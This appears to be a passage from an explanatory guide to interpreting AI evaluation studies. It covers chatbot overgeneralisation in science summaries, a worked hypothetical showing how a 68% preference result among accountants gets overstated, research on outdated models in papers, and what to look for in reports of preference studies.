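Asking most models for accuracy made them more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across all the abstracts, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and nobody knows why. The three Claude models were an exception, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by about three quarters.

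Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with human summaries of the 100 full articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise research for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds and likelihood are different. If, hypothetically, 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, just over twice the share.

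Two accounts then exaggerated the finding in the way the researchers had warned about. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The researchers had counted broader conclusions without judging whether they were true. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries, none of them written by Llama.

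In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, psychologist Matt Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Someone who asks about coffee and heart rhythm probably wants to know what coffee does, not what it did to the people in one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified, but argue that a person who asks only for a summary should get the original claim. They code a change of tense the same way as the dulaglutide summary, although that summary is much more likely to mislead a doctor.

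The models in this study are old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the leading models of 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rate single-sentence research conclusions. Compared with laypeople, both models rated unqualified claims, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as applying more widely, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as applying less widely. When choosing the best wording for a finding, ChatGPT-5 picked the unqualified version 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. This suggests that the preference for broad claims persisted in at least one newer model, but rating a sentence is a different task from summarising a paper.

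*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested summaries of clinical trials. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. But only one person did the scoring, on 51 examples.

### One result and six ways to overstate it

Suppose 12 accountants judge replies to questions from small-business owners, such as whether a van counts as an expense. Each accountant sees 50 pairs of short replies, with one reply written by an AI model and the other written in five minutes by one of eight other accountants. The judges must choose one reply from each pair without knowing who wrote which. They choose the model's reply in 408 of the 600 comparisons, or 68%.

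This is a strong result. If all the votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If each judge's votes are as alike as in the law study example (ρ = 0.05), it is about 7 points, which still leaves the model well ahead. But the result is easy to misstate.

The judges chose the replies they liked better, and a headline writer might turn that into "AI gives better answers". The judges' preference is evidence of quality, but clients may need something different. They might find the winning replies harder to follow, or misunderstand them and pay a penalty. The study didn't check the replies for errors or test whether clients understood the advice and acted on it correctly.

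"More accurate" is a narrower claim, but the votes can't support it even if the judges notice every mistake. For example, the model could make an error in 12 of 100 pairs and the accountants in 8, never in the same pair. The judges reject every reply with an error, so the model wins 8 of those 20 pairs. In the other 80, both replies are correct, and the model wins 60 because its explanations are clearer. The model therefore wins 68% of the comparisons but makes 50% more errors than the accountants. To compare accuracy, someone would have to check each reply against the tax rules and count the mistakes.

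The claim "AI beats accountants" leaves out which accountants were tested and how they worked. Eight people writing in five minutes, without seeing the client's records, may do much worse than they would at the office. One of the eight may also have beaten the model. Supporting the claim would require a representative sample of accountants working in their usual way, with results for each of them.

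The figure in "68% of accountants prefer AI" is a share of comparisons, not of accountants. The headline can't be true even of this panel, because 68% of 12 accountants is about 8.2. All 12 might have chosen the model in 34 of their 50 comparisons, or five might have chosen it every time and the other seven in slightly under half of theirs. In the second case, only 42% of the panel favoured the model. The study would need to publish each judge's votes to show how many did, and a claim about accountants in general would need many more judges.

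The claim that "AI can do 68% of the work" rests on a similar mistake about tasks. If accountants spend 5% of their week answering questions like these, even a perfect score would apply to only 5% of their work. Supporting the claim would require a record of how accountants spend their time and a test of whether the model's work on each kind of task is good enough to use.

The claim "AI can do accounting" is broader still, because accountants also match bank records to invoices, chase missing receipts, notice suspicious payments and take responsibility for the accounts they sign. To support it, researchers would have to give the model a business's raw records and check whether it could produce accounts that pass an audit.

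The data do allow a fairly strong sentence in place of each of these claims:

| Overstatement | Strongest sentence the data allow |
|---|---|
| AI gives better answers | Accountants on the panel preferred the AI's replies about two times in three. |
| AI is more accurate | The panel preferred the AI's replies, but nobody counted the errors. |
| AI beats accountants | In blind comparisons, the AI's replies usually beat ones that eight accountants wrote in five minutes. |
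| 68% of accountants prefer AI | Twelve accountants chose the AI's reply in 68% of comparisons. |
| AI can do 68% of the work | On one task, answering short written questions, the AI won 68% of comparisons. |
| AI can do accounting | An AI model can write short replies to accounting questions that accountants often prefer to a colleague's. |

The last sentence is still impressive, and an accurate headline can be short. It could be, for example, "Accountants prefer AI's short answers in blind test."

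### Claiming too little

It would also be a mistake to dismiss the 68% as a matter of taste, as people who distrust AI may do. The judges were accountants, who would probably reject a reply with an obvious tax error. If the two sets of replies had been equally appealing, a result this lopsided would be very unlikely, even after allowing for repeated votes by the same people. Preferences can also track correctness quite well, as they did when Remeli and Hardt's model judges ranked other models without an answer key.

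The accountants may have liked the model's replies only for their polish, but that claim needs evidence too. Matching the replies in style and having new judges compare them, as suggested for the law study, would test it. The sceptics would have a good case if the model's win rate fell to 50%, but not if it stayed near 68%.

Citing an old model's result as the limit of what AI can do today is also misleading, and may be common in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.5.

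The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. But the model a paper tested falls further behind whenever a company releases a better one, and other researchers may cite the paper for years.

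The wording of abstracts makes this harder to notice, because an estimated 52.5% of them drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give the invented example of a 2026 study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model, does badly at diagnosis without its most useful features, web search and extra reasoning. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The study may be sound, but the headline leaves out which model was tested and under what conditions.

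A result isn't wrong just because the model tested is outdated, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests on newer models. They also found no significant sign that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. But old failures tend to go out of date faster than old successes, because newer models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones and add to them. GDPval scores, for example, rose steeply in less than a year. If the accounting model had lost 68% of its comparisons, we could fairly conclude only that this model lost on that date.

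### What to look for in a report of a preference study

The most useful details are who the judges were, how many took part, and what question they answered when they chose. A reader also needs to know who wrote the competing answers and how much time and information those writers had.

The percentage needs a unit (comparisons, people or tasks) and a note on how the researchers counted ties. It also needs a margin of error that accounts for repeated votes by the same judge. Results for each judge are better still, because they would show whether five or all 12 of the accountants favoured the model.

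Readers need to know exactly which version of the AI system was tested, when, and whether it could search the web, use other tools or spend extra time reasoning. These details are often missing even from the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full papers they checked on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. It also matters whether the public can use the version that won, as the Llama 4 episode showed.

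A good study includes a separate check for errors. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) recommends that researchers analyse in detail why a model fails and justify why their test measures what they want to know. Readers should also check who paid for the study and whether the funder sells the model.

If a news story leaves out the number of judges or the version of the model tested, the best place to find them is the paper's methods section. A reader using an AI model to search the paper could ask it to quote the sentences that give these details, then check the quotations against the text.
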